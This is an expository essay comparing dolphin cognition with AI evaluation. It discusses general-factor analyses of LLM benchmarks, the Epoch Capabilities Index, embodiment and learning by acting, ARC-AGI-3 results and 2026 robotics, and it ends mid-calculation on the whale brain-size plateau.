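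Dolphins also have abilities that tests designed for people and apes leave out. One dolphin can identify an object that another is examining by listening to the echoes of the other's clicks. Humans would score close to zero on this task. Dolphins would rank well ahead of chimpanzees on tasks chosen to reflect what dolphins need, but last on Deaner's bent-wire task. Dolphins and great apes share too few tests for us to rank either above the other or to call them equal.

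### Tests that need hands

Some of the nine kinds of test in the 2006 primate analysis would need little change to suit dolphins. Dolphins can press paddles or touch objects with their beaks to pick the odd one out, or to choose between two sounds when the rewarded one changes. Herman's laboratory tested dolphins' memory for sounds, sights and places in similar ways and found it accurate. Animals without hands can take fair tests of memory, discrimination and abstract rules if the experimenter uses signals they perceive well.

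Other tests measure manual ability along with understanding. In one ladder problem for chimpanzees and macaques, the animal had to raise a rod of food rung by rung, using each hand in turn. A dolphin's failure at this would not show whether it understood the problem. The same is true of sorting objects into jars, and of the transparent cylinder in its usual form. The abilities that matter most to the argument from dolphins are also the hardest to test. They include working out how a mechanism works by taking it apart, making a tool for a later job, and planning a construction whose parts must be added in order. Sponge carrying and kelp rolling show that whales use objects, but they are too simple to test any of these abilities.

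A dolphin might be able to solve a mechanical puzzle without handling it. Captive dolphins point with their bodies to direct a human swimmer to an object, and check whether the person is paying attention. An experimenter could present a box with several latches and have a diver or a mechanical arm carry out each step the dolphin indicated. This would test whether the dolphin knows what to do without requiring it to grip anything. The reviews by Burkart's and Marino's groups include no experiment of this kind.

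Success in such a test would be strong evidence that dolphins understand more about mechanisms than they can ever use. Failure would be harder to interpret. A dolphin could score poorly because of a limit on what its brain can learn, or because it lacks the years of practice a chimpanzee of the same age has had at pulling, twisting and breaking things. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give young dolphins control of the arm for years before testing them.

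## Whether AI capability can be summed in one number

AI models are much easier to test than dolphins, because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of them. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. To look for a general factor, researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then apply the same factor analysis that psychologists use on people's test scores.

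### One strong factor

In an early study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in most human studies. They suggest two reasons for the difference. Programs don't get tired or lose concentration during a long test, and the benchmarks may have been too similar to each other. They prefer to say the factor measures achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, rather than intelligence.

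Later studies mostly find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. This implies that two benchmarks typically correlate at about 0.75, far more than tasks do in mice or pheasants. The paper treats the result partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

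*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor but found some links between tests that the factor couldn't explain. For example, scores on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems were more closely related than the factor predicted, probably because the exam includes science and maths questions. Another group had found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats these conflicting results as a sign that the sets of tests are not yet broad enough. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones.

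### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which is high if a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. The predicted score is

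1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the prediction is 50 per cent.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce these scores. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Only the difference between *C* and *D* matters, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

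On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. The table shows the predictions for WinoGrande and for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83% | 93% |
| Invented harder benchmark | 3% | 65% |

The same gain in capability adds 10 percentage points on one benchmark and 62 on another, so a sudden jump on a single benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a sudden jump in capability.

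For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI recalculates all scores when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI gives a score of 136.6 to one of the first, o1-mini, released in September 2024. The record rose to 142.7 with o1 that December and 147.1 with o3 in April 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

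Progress seems to have sped up before the first reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units of capability a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration. Their method is not very reliable, though, because it also detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

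### What the index predicts and what it leaves out

The index predicts many individual scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81 per cent of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues also compared it with time horizons, a measure of how long a task takes people if an AI model can complete it at a given success rate. Their formula,

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

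gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. It accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas the median for a single benchmark is 62 per cent. This is a useful check, but both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate strongly even if they had little else in common.

Ho and colleagues warn that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Their index also depends on which benchmarks they include, and these probably favour mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result, even though no model had answered a new question. The index therefore has the same weighting problem as Legg and Hutter's universal measure.

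The distances between scores also depend on assumptions. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of statistical model determines the size of these intervals, as it does for IQ points. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of how much more capable it is.

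Models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

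In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in these differences. He used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and estimated each model's missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark he lists. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests of office work, operating a computer and building factories in a video game, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

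The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues summarise it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This fits Anthropic's public emphasis on coding agents, although the heaviest weights are on computer use and office work rather than coding alone.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

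In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor peaked in 2023–24 and has weakened since. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half the scores are missing, because some tests did not yet exist when the early models came out, and developers had stopped reporting results on others by the time they released the later models.

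His main results therefore come from smaller sets. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Without the science test he had 22 models, and the figure was 93 per cent. He then divided these 22 by release date:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
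|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the joint improvement of all abilities in the second period to every company following the same recipe of bigger models and more data. Developers then started to specialise through reasoning models, training on code and tool use. He suggests that a second dimension has now appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts.

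The fall to 64 per cent, the most striking result, is based on only four models. With four models and normally distributed scores, the correlation between two unrelated tests is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Because some of these chance correlations are large, the first component of four unrelated tests would account for roughly 60 per cent of the variance on average. The 64 per cent figure therefore can't show whether the general factor has weakened. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that he has too few models to test the last period, and calls the second factor in that period a descriptive observation.

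He relies more on the five-benchmark comparison between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, which he considers a real divergence. The average correlation correspondingly fell from about 0.90 to 0.71. For one pair of tests, a fall of that size is less than one standard error at this sample size. Averaging over all ten pairs reduces the error less than it would if the pairs were independent, because they all come from the same few models.

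The fall could also happen without specialisation. Suppose each test score is the sum of a shared ability and random noise with a variance of 1. If the shared ability has a variance of 9 across models, two tests correlate at 9/10, or 0.90. If the models become more alike and that variance drops to 2.5, the correlation falls to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, although every test still measures the same ability. With five tests, the first component's share of the variance then falls from 92 to 77 per cent, the same fall that Krakauer found.

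Some signs suggest this happened. The second period includes GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. By the third period, the average score had risen from 59 to 80 per cent. Krakauer estimates that scores on the general-knowledge test level off at about 94 per cent, so the best models had fewer questions left on which they could differ. He explains that such saturation makes a benchmark useless for factor analysis, but he doesn't account for it when he compares the periods.

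The choice of models also affects the result. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a single sample, in order of release, the first component of the four-test set stayed above 90 per cent of the variance. He argues that the weak early models hide the later decline. Including them does widen the range of ability, which strengthens the correlations, but by the same reasoning, looking only at models from a few months narrows the range and weakens the correlations.

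Krakauer also removed the part of each score that release date could predict. All ten correlations remained positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. The general factor in his data is therefore not just a result of newer models being better at everything.

His evidence for trade-offs is weaker. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But all five tests have nearly the same weight in that component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, so the method would have produced about the same average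 whether or not models faced trade-offs.

The remaining correlations could still be informative. Competition maths correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school maths with programming (0.53). The first correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, but with seven models in each period, chance could explain much of the drop. Krakauer's data show a strong general factor and only suggest that models have become more specialised. Burnham's second component is somewhat better evidence of specialisation because it involves more benchmarks and matches what one company was trying to build.

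### Shared ability or shared scale

Bigger models trained with more computation tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated the effect within three families of Llama models, each trained with the same recipe. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.4 units of capability, which is more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is uncertain because each family had only four models.

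Size alone can make unrelated tests correlate. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of model size and have no other connection. Across models of all sizes, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, but among models of the same size the correlation will be zero. If the two tests instead correlate at 0.90, some connection remains at a fixed size. Its strength is

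(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47.

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for language model size. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect test scores, with an allowance for measurement error. Using results from a public leaderboard, Kearns found that the statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for its complexity, and that the dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model also predicted results on tests left out of the analysis better than an approach that combines principal components with scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size.

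This shows that researchers should account for size before treating the first factor as an ability, though a general ability may still exist. Greater size might improve one ability that every test uses, or it might improve many separate abilities. In either case the correlations could vanish among models of the same size, so researchers can't tell the two apart by controlling for size.

An experiment could test whether a model's performance on different tasks reflects one shared ability or several separate ones by varying the training data while keeping model size and total computation fixed. Developers could train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and another on ordinary text, then test both on tasks with no obvious connection to mathematics. If the first copy did better on many of them, that would be good evidence of a shared ability. If it improved only at mathematics, separate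 abilities would be more likely, although it might just have learned tricks for those particular problems.

Burnham calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability underlies tasks that look unrelated, so any real improvement helps with all of them. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve many at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers the companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but notes that such training might also generalise well.

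### What a general trend predicts about a new task

Scores on the index are a reasonable guide to which of two models will do better on a new test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two such benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's summary gives a lower correlation for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) than for those of the same kind (0.79), but its methods section swaps the two numbers. The better model is easier to predict when the two were released years apart. Almost any test would put GPT-2 XL, from 2019, below a model from 2025, but different tests may rank two models released in the same month differently.

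The score itself is much harder to predict, because it depends on the new test's difficulty and slope, which nobody knows until some models have taken it. A model with a capability of 2.65 would score 65 per cent on the invented benchmark in the table above, but less than 1 per cent if the benchmark's difficulty were 4 instead of 2.5. The best models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first, although scores on other tests had been rising for years. On MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which AI has to rebuild real programs from scratch, the best model had scored 56 per cent by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That model's place on the general scale would not have been enough to predict this score.

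How hard a task is for people can also be a misleading guide to how hard it is for AI models, because no single order of difficulty fits both. Many people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that AI evaluations measure generality, defined as average performance across a range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They point out that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. Measuring average performance doesn't require a hidden property called intelligence or a permanent list of tasks that define it. But the average depends on how much weight each task gets, and it predicts performance on a new task only if that task resembles those in the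 average.

Dhar and colleagues accept that an average is not enough, because one model may fail at easy tasks and another only at hard ones. They therefore add a second measure, generality, which is high when a model's successes are concentrated in a narrow band of difficulty. Generality needs to be read alongside a separate measure of capability, because a more capable model can score lower on it. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to a difficulty of 10 has a generality of 0.11, while one that solves every task up to 20 has a generality of only 0.04.

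If the deep world is closer to the truth, a model that improves on the index should also improve on a new task that its developers never considered, whereas in the contingent world it would improve mainly if its training included something similar. Burnham suggests measuring something unusual with a benchmark that no model was trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

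## What a system without a body can and cannot learn

Most AI benchmarks consist of text and pictures, so a model can do well on them without ever touching anything. Whether this limits what the model can learn depends on what people mean by embodiment. They use the word for at least three claims, which need different evidence:

- Thought consists partly of bodily activity, so a system without a body cannot think as we do.
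- Learning requires acting, because some knowledge never reaches a system that only receives information.
- Results in the world require some means of acting on it.

The case of the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby is a useful test of all three. After a stroke in 1995 he could move little more than his left eyelid, yet he composed a memoir and dictated it by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. He could clearly think with almost no voluntary movement. But he had already spent 43 years learning with a working body, so his case doesn't show that he could have learned without one. He also needed his eyelid and the assistant to get the memoir written down.

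Some theories of embodied thought are compatible with cases like Bauby's. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes grounded cognition as research on how concepts get their meaning from the senses and other bodily systems. On one well-known version, thinking about a kick partly re-enacts the brain activity of kicking, which a paralysed person could still do. The opposing view treats concepts as abstract symbols, much like words in an inner language. A language model trained only on text has no experience of kicking to re-enact, so studying one can show how much of the concept remains without it.

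### Robots without a central model

Programs that controlled robots in the 1980s usually built a model of the surroundings, made a plan in the model and then carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, left out most of the modelling and planning. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots built from layers that connect sensors to movement fairly directly. For example, one layer keeps the robot from hitting things, another makes it wander, and a third steers it towards distant places. No layer acts as a central planner. The robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

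Critics took Brooks to mean that a robot needs no internal picture of the world. A later review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he had rejected only explicit goals and the traditional kind of model, and that a robot could contain partial models of the world.

The robots are good evidence that some competent behaviour needs no central planner. They are weaker evidence about thought in general, because nearly everything an office robot has to react to is in front of it, whereas a plan for next week concerns things that no sensor can detect yet.

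Brooks also expected that researchers would have to understand perception and movement before they could understand reasoning, which evolved much later. He was largely right that perception and movement were harder to build, but AI did not develop in that order. Language models now solve research problems in mathematics, while tying a ribbon is still hard for a robot. A defender of Brooks could fairly answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so started with the results of a great deal of perception and movement. But even on this account, a system can acquire the knowledge without repeating the movements.

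*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepted his aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. It proposed operating systems and databases as environments. A program that looks for files, changes them and observes the results is acting in a real environment rather than a toy one, and experiments on it are much cheaper than experiments on a robot.

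### The passive kittens

In the best-known experiment on whether learning requires acting, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared ten pairs of kittens largely in the dark and then put them in a lighted carousel in 1963. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other along a matching path. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed what it saw through its own steps.

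Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens put out their paws as a surface approached, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at an oncoming object. The active kittens behaved normally, and the passive ones failed.

Seeing alone therefore did not teach the passive kittens to guide their movements by sight. But all three tests required a movement at the right moment, so they don't show what the passive kittens could recognise or remember. These kittens may also have learned to ignore what they saw, because none of it depended on what they did.

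*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people blind from birth understood and responded to colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people. They cannot have learned this by looking, so much of it presumably came from what others said. Tests of this kind don't settle whether they know what red *looks like*.

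But these studies don't show that a mind could do without a body. People born blind have four other senses, and they move around and handle things all their lives. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and internal sensations can partly stand in for sight, and that earlier studies tested only a narrow range of words, such as names of colours or objects. A language model is a more extreme case because it can lack every sense.

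### What text carries about the body

Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by four language models. They took the human ratings from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some questions, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, did not mention the senses. Others asked how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. The models received the same instructions as the people and rated every word four times.

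People don't fully agree about such questions, so Xu and colleagues judged the models against how closely people agree. For each model and question, they checked whether the model's ratings matched a person's detectably less well than another person's ratings did.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Cases in which a model was about as close to people as they were to each other |
|---|---|---|
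| Not about the senses | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Bodily actions | 5 | 2 of 20 |

The models tended to rate smells, tastes and actions done with the torso differently from people. All six successes in the lower two rows came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The concreteness of the words could not explain the differences.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worst on movement. Knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or people may write about it less. For example, people rarely describe in writing which muscles to tighten when picking up a cup. If lack of text is the reason, the models were missing data that could also be supplied without a body.

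A test of the effect of pictures helps to separate these explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, give correlations with people for the two OpenAI models:

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
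| How good or bad the thing is | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 improved most on the questions most closely related to sight. In the published study, a question's link with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. Although neither model had a body, the ratings for touch improved as well, which suggests that images also carry information about how things feel.

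But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained GPT-4, so Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of images. The pattern was also weaker for the Google models, where the link with sight accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation. Gemini was trained on images and video, yet on every sensory question, including the one about sight, its answers were further from people's than people's were from each other's. Images probably help, but they are clearly not enough to make a model answer these questions as people do.

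Ratings may also underestimate what a model has learned from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a recent study in which models gave much better sensory and motor ratings after a little extra training on some of the human answers. This training may have taught them something new about bodies, or only how people use the scale.

Newer models' answers to open-ended questions still differ from people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties that come to mind for abstract concepts. None of the 21 models tested gave answers that correlated with people's above 0.37. The models matched people more closely when asked for direct ratings, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The study also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to the senses, internal states and social life. So at least some models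 contain information about bodily experience that doesn't appear in their answers unless they are asked for it.

### Whether text and pictures lead to the same concepts

There is some evidence that models that learn from text and models that learn from pictures organise the world more similarly as they improve. If a body were essential to a concept, we would expect them to organise it quite differently. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared the two kinds of model using pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model treated as most similar, then checked how many of these a language model also treated as similar when given only the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models still organised most of the material differently.

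Other comparisons also find a partial match. Models trained only on text reproduce some of the relations that people see between colours. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' work, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) cite a study in which language models predicted how the brains of humans and other primates respond to what they see. They ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains some, a model trained on text learns partly from what other people have sensed.

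This evidence counts against the claim that a system needs a body of its own to form usable concepts. It cannot show whether human thought consists partly of bodily activity, because two systems can reach similar answers in different ways. For example, a child may add three and four by counting on her fingers, while a calculator gets the same answer without fingers.

### What acting adds to watching

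Xu and colleagues had to compare models that companies had already built. If they could have trained two copies of a model that differed only in whether they were trained on images, they could have measured the effect of images directly. Learners that only receive data always have this problem of confounding, in which something missing from the data affects both the supposed cause and the result.

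Suppose a program studies the records of 200 fields. Half have rich soil and yield 10 sacks of grain each, and half have poor soil and yield 5. Fertiliser has no effect on yield, but farmers use it on 80 of the rich fields and only 20 of the poor ones. The records list fertiliser and yield but not soil.

- Fertilised fields yield (80 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 9 sacks on average.
- Unfertilised fields yield (20 × 10 + 80 × 5) / 100 = 6 sacks on average.

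The fertiliser seems to add 3 sacks. A million more records of the same kind would only make this false estimate more precise. If the program could choose which fields to fertilise by tossing a coin for each, soil would no longer affect which ones got fertiliser, and the apparent benefit would shrink towards zero.

A system can still learn about causes without acting. If the records listed the soil, the program could compare fields with the same soil, and if they included a report of someone else's experiment, it could read the result. Text contains a vast number of such reports, but a passive learner can't get an answer that nobody has recorded.

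Acting also makes learning faster, even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a system has to find a whole number from 1 to 1,024 by checking whether it is larger than other numbers. If the system chooses each comparison, it can halve the possibilities every time and needs only 10. If the comparisons arrive at random, the system can still find the number, but it has to wait for the two comparisons that rule out the numbers just below and just above it. That takes about 1,500 comparisons on average, roughly 150 times as many.

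Language models may need so much text partly because they can't experiment with the world as children do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading, far more language than children need. But children presumably also benefit from starting with brains that evolution has already shaped, so we can't tell from this comparison how much experimenting helps.

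### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued broadly for learning by acting in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

Silver and Sutton argue that a system can match many human abilities by imitating people, but that it will be hard to surpass them this way. The system also inherits people's mistakes, they argue. One that imitated the thinkers of 300 years ago would have explained the world with Newton's mechanics. Physicists moved beyond that by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

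Silver and Sutton see a similar problem when people rate a system's proposals in advance. The system learns what the raters expect to work, and never discovers a good strategy that they underestimate. Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from what actually happens. For example, a system that gives health advice might learn from changes in a person's resting heart rate.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) also connects their argument with AlphaProof. The system started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more itself. The computer checked which ones were correct, so no human needed to read them.

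AlphaProof supports the case for learning from experience, but it is an unusually favourable example. A proof checker is fast, takes little compute and is never wrong, whereas a heart rate changes slowly and for many reasons. AlphaProof also began by learning from people, so it doesn't show that experience can replace human data entirely. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* fairly describes the paper as conceptual and forward-looking. The argument also doesn't require a body in the ordinary sense, since AlphaProof's entire environment is software.

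### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the test of game-like puzzles by Chollet and his colleagues, measures whether AI can learn this way in unfamiliar surroundings. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to press a key to find out what it does.

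The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, it is

(actions by a typical successful person / actions by the AI)²,

with a cap for AI systems that do better than people. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent on that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when the designers say that humans can solve every game, they don't mean that every human can.

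When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that passes information between model and game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats this as the score to use when comparing different companies' models. With a harness that used OpenAI's methods for keeping track of a long game, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. In one set of runs with that harness, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

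The earlier scores partly measured memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the standard harness. A model learns much less from an action if it can't remember why it took it. But Astra scored 62.7 per cent without this help, so better memory between turns can't explain the whole rise.

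Before the release, the designers expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems. Astra's results contradict this and are the clearest evidence that a system without a body can explore well. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Training on similar games could also have helped Astra. The designers think something similar inflated scores on their two earlier tests, so they kept the main test's games private and different from the public ones to make such inflation harder.

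Astra used its actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while the human participants earned about $13 for each game they tried.

The results support a limited version of the claim that learning requires acting. To find out something that nobody has recorded, a system has to act or rely on someone else to act for it, though pressing a few keys can be enough. Astra does not show that a system could have learned to explore from text alone, because models of this kind are usually also trained by trying things and receiving feedback.

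### Robots in 2026

Machines that learn to use a body have also improved, though the published numbers are harder to interpret. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot from its feet to its fingertips. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented its successor in November. Both models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement.

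DeepMind tested the November model on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, using a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the model succeeded 30 to 100 per cent more often than its predecessor, depending on the type of task, and worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. These are relative gains, so a 100 per cent improvement could mean a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent or from 45 to 90.

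The robots also worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, where they picked loose parts out of containers and arranged them in trays in the order needed for each car. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time. If this figure applies to whole trays, one tray in 25 needs correcting. If it applies to single parts, about a third of ten-part trays would need correcting, assuming errors are independent.

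The robots had several weeks of extra training for this job, so the 96 per cent shows how reliable they can become at a task they have practised. Neither that figure nor the relative gains give a success rate on unfamiliar tasks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult.

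Robots may lag behind language models mainly because they have had less to learn from. DeepMind's training data included 5,000 hours, or about seven months, of object handling recorded with touch sensing. This is only part of the data, but it is tiny compared with 20,000 years of reading. To get more practice, DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn camera recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated trials. If simulated practice carries over to real objects, a robot can learn much about handling things before it touches them. DeepMind says the simulated practice helped, but the factory figure combines its effect with that of practice on real robots.

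The model also runs on different bodies, including a humanoid whose five-fingered hands each have 22 independent movements and a robot with simple two-fingered grippers. Infobae reports that a shared sense of touch lets robots apply what one of them has learned to tasks that the others have never faced, though it gives no success rate. Such transfer would be some evidence against Chollet's suggestion that a mind is tied to the body it developed with, as in his example of the human brain in an octopus. But engineers built this model to work with several bodies, and it still needed weeks of practice for one factory job.

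The best supported of the three claims about embodiment is that a system needs some means of acting. However well a model understands a tray of car parts, it can't fill the tray without a robot or a person to move the parts. But this limits what a system can do at a given moment, and developers can change that much faster than evolution could give a dolphin hands. They can connect the same model to a gripper, a humanoid robot or a computer, and many tasks need only the computer.

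## What the dolphin case implies for the limits of AI

The sparse fossil record suggests that relative brain size in toothed whales has stayed roughly level for about 14 million years. How much this plateau should change anyone's view of AI depends on how likely it would be under each possible explanation.

### How much a plateau can show

Suppose someone considers two explanations. Either the costs of a larger brain caught up with its benefits, or intelligence reached a ceiling. Before looking at any fossils, this person thinks the first is three times as likely, which gives the ceiling a 25 per cent chance. Both explanations make a long halt likely. If the chance of a halt is 90 per cent under the first and 95 per cent under the second, the odds after seeing the fossils are

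3 × (0.90 / 0.95) = 2.84 to 1.

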